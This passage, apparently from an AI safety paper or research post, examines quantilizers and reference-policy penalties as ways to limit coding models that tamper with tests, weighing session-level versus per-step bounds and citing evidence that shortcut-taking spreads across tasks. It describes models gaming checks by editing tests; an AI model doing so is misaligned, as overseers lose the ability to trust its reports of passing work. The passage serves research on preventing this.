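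Both quantilizers and reference penalties need a reference policy that rarely cheats. Human programmers sometimes edit tests, often for good reasons, and a record of their edits doesn't always show why. The rate of cheating also has to be measured over whole working sessions. If one session in 1,000 involves tampering, a 0.1-quantilizer over complete sessions tampers in at most one session in 100, but quantilizing each step separately gives no such limit. A model already trained with reinforcement learning may be a worse reference than human programmers. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that models which learn shortcuts on some tasks also take shortcuts on others, so a penalty for diverging from such a model could preserve the cheating it was meant to prevent.
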